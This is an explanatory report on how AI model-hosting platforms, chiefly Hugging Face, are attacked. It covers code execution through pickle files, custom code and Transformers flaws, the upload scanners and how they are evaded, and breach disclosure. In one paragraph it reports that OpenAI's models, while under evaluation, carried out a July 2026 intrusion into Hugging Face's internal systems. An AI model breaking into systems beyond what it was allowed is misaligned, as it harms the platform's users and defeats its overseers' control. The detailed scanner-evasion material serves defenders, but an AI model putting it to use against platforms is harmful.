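# How AI model-hosting platforms are attacked, and why their operators may be slow to disclose breaches

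## What model-hosting platforms do and where they can be attacked

A model-hosting platform is a service where people publish, download and run AI models and datasets. The largest is Hugging Face, run by a company of the same name. It holds more than 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million small apps, according to its *Hub documentation*. It has grown quickly from 752,269 models in July 2024, the count given in *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), which compared 15 such platforms. In a review of the field, Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users for 2025 and verified accounts at more than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

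Other platforms differ in size and emphasis. Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation started ModelScope in November 2022. It is China's largest model-hosting platform, and China Daily reported in January 2026 that it had over 140,000 models and 20 million users. Kaggle had 355,251 datasets and 5,932 models when Zhao and colleagues counted them. PyTorch Hub listed 52 models. Most of what follows concerns Hugging Face, because researchers have studied it most and because the July 2026 break-in happened there.

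### From upload to load

To share a trained model, a developer creates a repository, which is a named and versioned folder on the platform, and uploads the files to it. The repository usually holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and a configuration file that describes the model's structure. Sometimes it also holds Python code. The platform records each change as a commit with its own identifying code (a hash), so anyone with access can read the history or retrieve an older version.

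A user can load a model with one line of code, without having to open and inspect its files. In Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models, the user calls `from_pretrained()` with the name of a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library then downloads the configuration and the weights, uses the configuration to choose the model class and build a model with random weights, and replaces those weights with the downloaded ones.

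That one line can run code that the uploader wrote. One way is through the weights file. PyTorch, the framework most of these models use, traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file can run code. Transformers now loads weights from safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and their descriptions, when a repository offers it.

The other way is open and intended. Researchers who invent an architecture that the library does not yet contain upload the Python code that defines it alongside the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that every user would otherwise have to rebuild the architecture by hand. The practice is not rare, as they analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five platforms. To load such a model,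 the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`, and the uploader's code then runs with the same privileges as any other Python program on that machine. Hugging Face advises users to pin the load to one commit so that later changes to the code do not reach them, but pinning does not protect them if the code was malicious from the start.

### What the platform runs on its own machines

Besides storing and serving files, Hugging Face opens and runs strangers' uploads itself, so this danger affects the platform as well as the people who download from it.

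Dataset previews are the least obvious case. Visitors to a dataset's page can browse its rows immediately because machines have already processed the files. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* describes a queue of jobs, a set of workers (machines or containers that process users' files automatically) and a cache of results. One job lists the parts of a dataset, another extracts the first 100 rows, and a third downloads the whole dataset, converts it to a table format called Parquet and publishes the result. The system is meant to convert every dataset on the platform, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer documentation*. A stranger who uploads a dataset can therefore cause one of the operator's machines to open it, without having to trick a person into doing so.

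Spaces is a service for running users' code. Each Space is an app written by a user, typically to demonstrate a model. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* explains that a Space is a repository, and that the platform rebuilds and restarts the app after every commit. The app can be nearly any Python program or container, which is a package that holds a program and everything it needs, and isolates it from other programs. By default, each Space gets two processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and its owner can rent graphics processors. The platform blocks network requests except through three ports. Most Spaces that need computing power now require a paid plan, which probably makes throwaway accounts slightly more expensive for attackers.

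Many Spaces also need secrets, such as passwords, keys or tokens for other services. Once an owner has entered a secret, nobody can read it back from the settings page. But the running app still receives it, so any hostile code that gets inside the app can read it too.

Hosted inference means running a model on somebody else's machine and getting only the answers back. Visitors can try many models in the browser, and programs can send requests through a service called Inference Providers. Hosted inference shifts the risk of loading the model's files from the user to the server that runs the model.

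These parts all rely on access tokens, which are secret strings that let a program act as a user. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types: a read token gives access to everything its owner can read, a write token can also change repositories, and a fine-grained token covers only the resources its owner names. If an employee has write access to an employer's repositories, anyone who finds the employee's write token has it too.

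### Four routes of attack

Whose machine runs the hostile code matters a great deal here, because it largely settles who is in a position to notice.

The simplest attack is to upload a harmful file and wait for someone to load it. In June 2026, researchers at Pluto disclosed that one malicious field in a model's configuration file could run an attacker's code on the machine of anyone who loaded the model with a vulnerable version of Transformers. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported that loading the model required no special option and gave no warning.

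A malicious file harms whoever loads it and everything their machine can reach, such as cloud accounts and other servers. The operator can find the file because it sits in the operator's own storage, and outside researchers can find it too if the repository is public. Zhao and colleagues, working with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, ran a detector on a mirror of Hugging Face for more than three months, covering over 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. They found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts, some built to steal browser passwords or give the attacker remote control.

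That is about one model in 7,700. The figure is a minimum, since it counts only what the detector recognised, and it does not measure how many people loaded those files. The operator would struggle to find that out, because it can see downloads but not the computers where the code later runs.

A harmful file in an unknown account may get few downloads. By Hugging Face's own figures, about half of the models on its platform have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. Attackers therefore have good reason to impersonate a trusted account or take one over. If an engineer leaves a write token for an employer's repository in a public notebook, anyone who finds it can replace a file in that repository. The next person to load the model will still see the correct name and badge and the usual download count.

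An attacker does not need to capture the account. Siddiq and colleagues describe an easier method, in which the attacker copies a good model, alters its code and publishes the copy as an improved release. Zhao and colleagues add that an attacker can register a name that a respected organisation has abandoned.

The victims are the name's rightful owner, whose private repositories may be open to the thief, and the people who trusted the name. The owner has the best chance of noticing a captured account, because only the owner can be sure it did not make a particular commit. The operator cannot easily tell a stolen token from one in normal use. An organisation could recognise an account that only imitates it, but has no particular reason to look for one.

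In one variant, neither of them would see anything. Siddiq and colleagues consider an attacker who alters a model on its way to the user, through a compromised mirror or a poisoned cache of downloaded files, while the original repository stays clean.

An attacker can use a hosted app to reach the operator's hardware. The attacker publishes an ordinary-looking Space whose code exploits a flaw in the container software to break out onto the underlying machine. The code can then try to read the secrets of other customers whose apps share that machine.

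In July 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found such a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use graphics processors. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, uses it to illustrate how a flaw in one popular component can expose customers of many cloud providers at once. An escape can harm customers who downloaded nothing and trusted no impostor, because their containers share a machine with the attacker's. These customers have almost no way to notice, because they can see inside their own containers but not the machine underneath. The operator can see that machine, and perhaps so can the cloud company that rents it to the operator.

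The last route is a breach of the operator's internal systems. In July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's workers, and the intruder moved from there into several internal clusters. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. Five days after the first public notice, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models had carried out the intrusion while under evaluation.

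A breach of this sort can in principle harm every user, since internal systems may give access to private repositories, tokens and the files that other users download. The extent of the harm depends on which systems the intruder reached. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces. The company detected the breach through its own monitoring. Users would probably not have noticed it, because a token keeps working for its owner after an intruder copies it from a server.

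One of these routes can lead to another. The July intruder got in with a harmful file, and an intruder who steals users' tokens from internal systems can then take over accounts.

### Telling people about flaws and telling them about break-ins

In security, "disclosure" can mean reporting a breach or reporting a vulnerability, which is a flaw that attackers could exploit. In 2026, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, disclosed that the Transformers library could fetch a Python file from a stranger's repository and save it to the user's disk before checking whether the user had agreed to trust that repository. Such a notice lists the versions to avoid, but it does not imply that anyone has been attacked.

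Disclosing an incident means telling others that a break-in happened, what the intruder reached and how they should respond. In its July 2026 notice, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, and said it would contact affected parties directly as required.

Operators often say little about flaws in their own servers. According to the Atlantic Council, cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws that require no action from customers. Microsoft and Google committed in 2024 to issuing public identifiers for critical flaws of this kind, but each provider decides what counts as critical. There is a reasonable case for not disclosing these flaws, since users have nothing left to do once the operator has repaired its own server. But a flaw without an identifier cannot enter the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known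 to have used, so officials lose one way of warning people.

The case is much weaker for break-ins, because there is often something the user can do. An operator could deal with stolen access tokens alone by cancelling them. Hugging Face even lets anyone who finds a leaked token cancel it immediately, and then emails the owner. But the secrets inside a Space may give access to accounts with other companies, and Hugging Face cannot cancel those secrets. It also cannot check a model that is already on a user's computer, or judge how much a leaked private dataset will harm the people described in it. General advice to replace tokens does little about these problems. The user has to know that a break-in happened, and preferably which repositories and dates it affected.

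A company can refuse to acknowledge an incident if no law or policy requires it to disclose one. The Atlantic Council cites Oracle's communications in 2025 as an example. Silence matters less when a harmful file is in a public repository, because an outside researcher may find the file and publish the finding. Users mostly depend on the operator to tell them about an escape or an internal breach.

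## How a model file can run code when it is loaded

Loading a model file is often more like running a small program than opening a document. Files in Python's pickle format can run code when loaded because of how the format is designed, and Python's developers have warned about this for more than twenty years. Python's *3.14.6 Security*, a page from the manual for version 2.2, already advised against loading pickles of dubious origin. The current manual page, Python's *pickle*, is more direct: "Only unpickle data you trust."

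### Pickle, one instruction at a time

Pickle turns an object in a running Python program into a string of bytes, and later turns the bytes back into an equivalent object. A trained model is harder to save this way than a number or a list, because it consists of many other objects, some of which Python can recreate only by calling the right function. Pickle therefore saves an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When someone loads the file, Python carries out the instructions in order, as Hugging Face explains in its documentation.

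*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the small virtual machine inside Python that does this work. It keeps a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to or take from. Most instructions put a plain value on the stack, such as a number or a piece of text. A few are more powerful. One imports a function or class by name, and another takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. When the instructions end, whatever is on top of the stack becomes the loaded object.

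The format does not limit which function the file may name. It can be anything that Python can import on that machine, including functions that delete files or start other programs. The import instruction is dangerous even without a call, as Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) points out, because importing a Python module runs the code in it. (Trail of Bits is an American security company.)

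A file's author chooses which function runs on loading through `__reduce__`, a method that any Python class can define. The method returns a function and its arguments, and pickle writes both into the file. Legitimate libraries need this feature too. For example, a class that represents a block of weights might return a function that reads the weights from disk.

For a harmless demonstration, somebody could write a class whose `__reduce__` method returns `print`, the function that displays text, along with the text "Hello from the file". The saved file then amounts to five steps:

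1. Import the function `print`.
2. Put the text on the stack.
3. Pack the text up as a set of arguments.
4. Call the function with those arguments and put the result on the stack.
5. Stop, and return whatever is on top.

Anyone who loads this file sees the line appear on the screen, even if they never use the loaded object. They do not need a copy of the author's class, because the file refers only to `print`. Loading the file returns an empty value because `print` returns nothing.

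A malicious author would name a different function, such as one that passes a command to the operating system. That command runs with all the permissions of the person who loaded the file. Some of the pickle files researchers have found on Hugging Face open a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's computer. The file can also contain a working model, so the victim may notice nothing. Kellas and colleagues also consider files that replace one of the model's own methods with the attacker's function, which runs later, when somebody uses the model.

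A large PyTorch file can be unsafe to load even though nearly all its bytes are plain numbers. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the file is a ZIP archive that stores the raw weights in one folder and the instructions for assembling them in a separate pickle file. An attacker can make the model file run code when it is loaded by changing only the pickle file.

Insiders can also put malicious code in model files. *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice by mikaylagawarecki on PyTorch's developer forum, cites a ByteDance intern who attacked large training runs, partly by putting code into checkpoints (saved copies of a model). Downloading only from reputable accounts would not have prevented this.

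### A format without instructions

The cleanest remedy is to have no instructions in the file. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 for this purpose. A safetensors file begins with a description of each block of numbers (its name, type, shape and position), followed by the numbers themselves. A loader reads the description and copies the numbers into memory. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure and cite independent audits of it.

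Safetensors stores a model's weights but, unlike pickle, not the Python object around them. This works well for a standard language model, which the loading library can build from its own code. It is awkward for libraries that expect a saved model to include custom classes or other data.

The format also secures only the weights file. The configuration file and any Python code still come from the same stranger.

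### Restricting what a pickle may do

For people who have to load pickles, PyTorch offers weights-only loading, introduced in version 1.13 in November 2022. This replaces Python's pickle reader, which imports whatever the file names, with a stricter one that allows only a fixed list of functions and classes, mostly those needed to rebuild blocks of weights. If the file names anything else, loading stops with an error. Weights-only loading has been the default since version 2.6.

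PyTorch's developers acknowledge that a malicious file can still make the program hang or crash despite this protection. They also try to prevent memory corruption, but do not promise that they have succeeded.

A more serious problem became public in April 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, reports that a malicious file could run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with weights-only loading switched on. It rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, wrote in the advisory text reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation treated weights-only loading as safe, and that people used it for that reason.

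Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and was the first release to make weights-only loading the default. The flaw therefore mattered mainly to users of older versions who had switched this protection on themselves. Users who kept the old default were loading ordinary pickles, which an attacker could use to run code without the flaw.

Zhou later found a second flaw, which OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) recorded in January 2026. The strict reader did not properly check some instructions, or check that the amount of data in a file matched the amount declared. A malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code that way. Version 2.10.0 fixed this. Despite the restriction, the current manual page, PyTorch's *torch.load*, still says never to load data from an untrusted source.

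Developers can fix flaws like these, but it is harder to deal with the many legitimate files that the strict reader refuses. Kellas and colleagues selected the 1,500 most popular repositories that held only pickle models and managed to examine 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model needed a function not on PyTorch's list of allowed functions. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month.

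When a load fails, PyTorch displays an error message saying that users can either switch off the protection or add the missing function to the list of allowed functions, if they trust the source. Few users can reliably judge an unfamiliar function name, and switching off the protection is easier.

Some libraries turn off weights-only loading for their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its own code because its models would not load otherwise. One of those models has been downloaded over a million times, and its users lose the protection without seeing a warning from PyTorch.

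### PickleBall's rules for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to load more of these files safely. A Flair model needs different functions from an image-recognition model, so a single list of allowed functions will be too short for some models and too permissive for others. PickleBall works out a separate list for each library from the library's source code, which largely shows what its models contain.

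PickleBall does this before anyone loads a model. It starts from the class that defines the model. If that class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall records the function that the method returns and examines the types of the arguments. Otherwise it records the class itself and moves on to its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for each new class until no new classes are left.

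The result is a list of names that a model file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For YOLOv11, a library for recognising objects in images, the lists contain 1,816 names and 61 functions. Generating both lists takes a median of 14 seconds per library.

A modified pickle reader then enforces the lists. If the file tries to call a function that is not on the short list, loading stops with an error. If it tries to import a name that is not on the long list, the reader supplies an inert placeholder, which causes an error only if something later tries to use it. The placeholder is useful because saved models often contain leftovers from training, such as optimiser settings, that are not needed to run the model.

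The test set had 252 apparently harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Scanners that look for suspicious files had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and correctly loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%). A model counted as correctly loaded if it loaded without an error and gave the same output on a test input as it did without restrictions. Weights-only loading also blocked every malicious model, but loaded only 157 of the harmless ones (62.3%).

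| Library | Harmless models tested | Loaded with weights-only | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

For most libraries, PickleBall makes no difference to which models load. Its advantage comes from four libraries whose models PyTorch's default list rejects entirely. The two YOLO libraries account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, which Kellas and colleagues attribute to inconsistent naming. A model file may refer to a component by a shorter name than the one in the library's code, which looks fixable. PickleBall's overall loading rate of 79.8% depends heavily on which libraries were tested, so it is a poor guide to how many of the platform's pickle models would load.

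PickleBall's perfect score against malicious files should also be treated with some caution, because the sample is small and the people who made most of those files were not trying to defeat PickleBall. An attacker who knew the lists of permitted functions might be able to combine some of them into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack, but they do not rule it out.

*SafePickle* (2026), which proposes detecting malicious files instead, objects that any safe loader still has to open a potentially harmful file, which may get past the loader's restrictions. Both of Zhou's flaws support this objection. *SafePickle* also criticises PickleBall for making users write a policy by hand, which seems overstated, since PickleBall is designed to produce the policy automatically. PickleBall does require some manual work, because five of the 16 libraries needed small edits to their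 source code before it could analyse them, and somebody has to generate new lists when a library changes.

Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that can enforce a list of safe imports after the user adds one line of code. According to Kellas and colleagues, people wrote the tool's lists by hand, and only for selected libraries.

### Why pickle survives

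Kellas and colleagues checked the model formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. At the last point, in March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 such repositories contained a pickle model. By their count, 21% of models were available only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded and over 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

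Repositories that offered only pickle files had about 400 million downloads a month. Those downloads were still increasing, although use of the whole platform was growing too. All repositories containing pickle had more than 2.1 billion monthly downloads, but that number overstates the danger because about 1.7 billion of them came from repositories that also offered safetensors, which Transformers loads in preference to pickle. The proportions may well have changed since March 2025.

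Pickle remains in use partly because people rarely choose it deliberately. PyTorch's ordinary save function uses it, so a researcher who follows the usual steps produces a pickle file without thinking about formats. Pickle can also save almost any Python object, whereas converting a model to another format takes work and sometimes fails. Even after converting a model, people often leave the old file in the repository for users with older software.

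The developers of three new models, Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, released their weights as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found that people who adapted those models sometimes uploaded the results with an extra pickle file. That file only recorded the training settings.

### Code that comes with the weights

A repository can also deliver code without pickle. The most direct way is to include custom Python code, which runs when a user sets `trust_remote_code`. A cautious user can read this code first, which is much harder with a binary pickle. But the permission is all or nothing, so the user cannot allow the code to define a model without also allowing it to read their passwords.

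Some other model formats can also carry code. Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets developers define a model layer as their own Python function, which can be saved with the model. Recent versions don't load such functions unless the user turns off a safety setting. Kellas and colleagues list HDF5, which Keras long used for saved models, and PyTorch's TorchScript as formats that can hold executable content. They add that attackers could, in certain settings, abuse operations permitted by TensorFlow's SavedModel format and by ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, but they know of no real attacks that have done so.

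The repository of a chat model usually also includes a chat template, a short text that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects. Developers typically write it in Jinja, a language originally meant for producing web pages. Because Jinja has loops and conditions, the template is a small program. If software runs it without restrictions, a malicious template could reach ordinary Python functions, so the usual defence is to run templates in a sandbox that blocks such access.

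### Flaws in the loading library

A user who refuses custom code is safe only if the library enforces the refusal. In 2026, researchers found several ways Transformers failed to enforce it.

Pluto Security's *unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* traces the configuration-file flaw in the transformers library to a combination of features. The library copied every entry in a downloaded configuration file into its own settings, including entries intended only for internal use. One internal setting selected the attention kernel, a piece of code that speeds up one of the model's main calculations, and the library could download kernels from repositories on Hugging Face. An attacker's configuration file could therefore make the library download and run the attacker's code without the user's approval.

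Safetensors would have made no difference, because the weights were not involved. The library's developers had evidently seen part of the danger, since their code filtered the public version of the setting when reading a configuration file, but not the internal version.

NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto, which found the flaw, gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 up to 5.3.0, and says it exposed only users who had also installed an optional package called `kernels`. Pluto's account is probably more accurate, since it identifies the change that introduced the flaw on 29 August 2025. In either case, the advice for users is to upgrade to 5.3.0 or later.

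The attack's reliance on the optional `kernels` package greatly limited its reach. Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions while the flaw was open, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`, less than 1% as many. One company's automated systems can account for thousands of downloads, so these figures don't show how many machines were exposed, but the exposed group must have been far smaller than the 232 million figure suggests. Pluto argues that this group included the most valuable targets, such as servers with graphics processors and cloud credentials, which seems right. Pluto demonstrated that the attack worked, but did not report that anyone had used it against real victims.

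Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto reported it on 23 February. The new version ignores the dangerous internal entries and requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside an official collection. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted entries to a list of forbidden ones, since the developers may overlook some entries that should be forbidden.

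The public record of the vulnerability appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the repair. Until then, the release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a line about routine kernel fixes, without indicating its severity. One reason to wait is that a detailed notice also informs attackers while many people are still running the old version. But people who do not know that an upgrade is urgent tend to put it off. Nearly three months after the repair, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

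OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another flaw, in how Transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. The library read `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded configuration file and used that value when loading a further component. The uploader could therefore give consent on the user's behalf, even when the user had explicitly refused. The flaw that CERT/CC disclosed, in which the library saved a stranger's Python file before checking for consent, was a milder failure of the same protection.

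According to MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), versions of Hugging Face's robotics library LeRobot through 0.5.1 unpickled data received over a network connection without checking who had sent it. The record rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The attacker needed network access to the program, but the victim did not have to download a model. This makes it more like an attack on an exposed server than a malicious model file, although both exploit the same property of pickle.

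It is unclear whether Hugging Face has fixed the flaw in LeRobot. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), the 7 July announcement of the next version, does not mention the flaw, and the MITRE record predates that release.

Pluto compares its Transformers finding with the 2025 flaw in PyTorch. In both cases, an attacker could bypass an option that users of a popular library relied on to make loading safe. Pluto therefore advises treating every load as if it ran the uploader's code, whatever the settings. This means loading models inside an isolated container that holds no credentials and cannot make outgoing network connections. Malicious code may still run there, but there is little for it to steal and no easy way to send data out.

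## How platforms scan uploads, and how much the scanners catch

Loading every model in an isolated container takes effort, and many users rely on the platform to check the files. Scanners are the most widely deployed protection against malicious pickles, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), and Hugging Face runs several. They recognise most of the malicious files researchers found in earlier years. They do much worse against files built to evade them, and most of their alarms are probably for harmless models.

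### Reading a pickle without loading it

A scanner can inspect a pickle safely because it can read the instructions without carrying them out. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a scanner that uses a tool included with Python to go through the file one instruction at a time and note the name of every function or class the file would import. If it scanned the harmless file described earlier, which displays a line of text when loaded, it would note the name `print` without displaying the text.

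The scanner then checks these names against a denylist, an allowlist or both. A denylist holds dangerous functions, such as `exec`, which runs any text as Python code. An allowlist holds functions that ordinary models need. Hugging Face uses both, but many names are on neither. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scanner leaves the decision to the user in those cases. The platform displays the imported names beside the file and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof" and that users remain responsible for checking what they load.

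Scanners can tell little about what a file will do from just the names of the functions it calls. Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, can help an attacker reach a forbidden function, but many ordinary models also use it. When Zhao and colleagues filtered models and dataset scripts for risky calls, `getattr` made up 91.2% of the results (4,231 of 4,639), and they found no malicious uses of it. Their detector therefore had a second stage, which extracted the suspicious code and traced where its data came from and where it went. Code that reads details of the user's system and then sends them to an outside server is much more suspicious than code that does only one of these things.

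### Five scanners and a label

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's uploads go through five scanners. PickleScan, an open-source tool, reads pickle files in the way just described. Hugging Face contributed to it after building a similar tool internally. The security company Protect AI makes Guardian, and the software company JFrog makes another model scanner. The other two, ClamAV and VirusTotal, are general malware scanners. ClamAV used to miss pickle attacks, but Cisco, which develops it, has since added checks for threats specific to AI models. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its results would appear beside files on Hugging Face.

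JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms. The scanner analyses what any code in a model file does, because harmless models contain code too, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Its results can therefore differ from Hugging Face's. JFrog tells customers in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog does not consider it malicious, or vice versa.

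Hugging Face does not automatically block files that its scanner flags. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform scans every file at each commit. If it finds an unsafe one, it shows visitors a warning and advises the repository's owner to remove the file. An attacker who owns the repository has no reason to follow that advice, though an owner who uploaded the file by accident may well do so.

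People who load a model with one line of code may never open the web page where the label appears. Protect AI pointed out in an early review that programs downloading flagged files received no warning.

A missing label doesn't mean that a file is safe either. The scan may still be waiting or running, or it may have failed. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 685 of 9,544 pickle files (7.2%) in popular new repositories had no valid scan result.

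Some platforms scan less. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded clearly labelled test models to three other model-hosting services. ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for model files. OpenCSG, a Chinese platform, had one, but it did not scan the upload.

All these tools look for hostile code, so they would not notice a model whose weights somebody had altered to make it misbehave.

### The 2024 studies

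Many of the figures people still quote about malicious models come from two 2024 studies. Both describe the platform before it added JFrog's scanner and VirusTotal.

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) examined the 4,023 most downloaded of the 555,755 model repositories that Hugging Face listed in March 2024. These contained 22,834 model files, of which 13,466 (59%) used formats that the researchers considered unsafe. Their broad definition of unsafe formats included NumPy and ONNX, which Zhao and colleagues classed as not vulnerable to code injection.

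Casey and colleagues then tried to turn 10,528 of the files into attacks. They added code that wrote a small text file, loaded the altered copies on their own machines and checked whether the text file appeared. The added code ran in 10,096 files (96%), and most failures were caused by a missing software library.

A success rate as high as 96% was to be expected, because anyone who can alter a pickle can make it run code. It does not mean that 96% of models had a flaw. For 1,906 of the successes, which involved ONNX and TorchScript files, the victim would also have had to run the added code deliberately. The experiment confirms how the formats work, but it does not measure how often attackers exploit them.

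By the study's count, Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 5,137 of the 13,466 files in supposedly unsafe formats, or 38%. Nearly all of the other files were presumably harmless, so the remaining 62% is not a measure of missed malware. Over half of the unlabelled files (4,857) were in NumPy, ONNX or HDF5 format, which the scanner did not cover. The remaining 3,472 are harder to explain, because they used PyTorch's formats or other kinds of pickle.

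To find deliberately malicious models, Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models inside a container and recorded what each one did. Their tool flagged 86 files, and manual review reduced these to 14:

| What the file did when loaded | Files | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a backdoor connection to an outside machine | 9 | Working attack code |
| Opened a web browser and displayed a message | 3 | Test |
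| Listed the files in a folder | 1 | Test |
| Printed "pwnd!" | 1 | Test |

The nine backdoors all used the same code with different addresses, so they may represent only one or two authors.

Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Of the models, 76 used some form of the pickle format and 15 were Keras models with code in a custom layer. Some of the finds were researchers' experiments, but others were plainly criminal, including a repository with a program that closed Chrome, decrypted the user's saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to a remote server.

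Others are hard to classify. One account had published ten models labelled "for research use", with warnings not to download them. But the models opened reverse shells to machines in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, so anyone who ignored the warnings would have given a stranger control of their computer, whatever the uploader intended.

### Later finds and newer counts

The code in those ten models resembled that of goober2, a model that JFrog reported in 2024 and that has since disappeared from the platform. JFrog had flagged around 100 models in all. About half could hijack objects on the user's device and about a fifth opened a reverse shell, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. JFrog acknowledged that other security researchers might have uploaded some of these models, but still considered them hazardous.

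In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two more models with working reverse shells, though this does not establish who uploaded them or whether anyone fell victim to them. PickleScan had missed the models, partly because of an unusual kind of compression, according to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, ReversingLabs researcher Zanki blamed the scanner's reliance on a denylist, which cannot keep up as threats change.

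The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. These figures do not establish the article's conclusion that the problem had grown since 2024. Roughly 1.3% of the models had some issue, about 100 times the share that Zhao and colleagues found to be malicious, most likely because "suspicious" covers far more than malware. An earlier Protect AI review of more than 400,000 models found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code, including 1,347 that Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe. That review had a similar limitation, because a model that can run code may have a legitimate reason to.

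In the newest count, Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Kellas and colleagues had found pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, but their sample included older ones. Together, the figures suggest that people publishing new models increasingly avoid pickle, while many old files remain.

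Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files in the new sample. It labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless, so the label seems to have produced only false alarms in these popular repositories. It could still be useful elsewhere, because popular repositories are where one would least expect malware.

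### Why the lists stay incomplete

A denylist works well against files that call dangerous functions by their usual names, but attackers can also call them indirectly. Python's standard library and popular packages contain tens of thousands of functions, some of which call a dangerous function internally. A malicious file can name one of these outer functions, which is not on the list and often sounds harmless.

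Liu and colleagues searched for such functions in Python's library and three common packages. A program picked out candidates, a language model wrote and tested attacks with them, and the researchers added more by hand. This produced 133 usable functions. A scanner's developers can add all 133 to their denylist, but other packages will contain more, and new versions may introduce others. An allowlist would flag many legitimate models, just as weights-only loading refuses many.

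A scanner also has to find the pickle before it can check any names. Model files often wrap pickles in archives or compressed data, and the scanner may not unpack these in the same way as the software that loads the model. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes through which five popular frameworks can load a pickle. They tested the open-source tools PickleScan and ModelScan, Hugging Face's version of PickleScan, and Protect AI's online scanner. All four missed even an obvious attack through 19 of the routes. They also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error on a file that would still load, and seven of these worked on all four scanners.

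Protect AI's scanner did best but still missed 89% of the 133 functions. The others missed all or nearly all of them. In September 2025, Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the scanners did not detect it.

Developers' responses were mixed. Protect AI accepted some of the reports, updated its scanner and paid the researchers $6,000. Over 40 other reports were still under review when the researchers wrote their paper. Keras fixed one loading route in version 3.9.0. NVIDIA fixed one of two routes in NeMo, its toolkit for building models, but postponed a decision on the other for a year because it was "unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable". The developers of TorchServe, which runs PyTorch models on servers, considered the reported route an intended feature.

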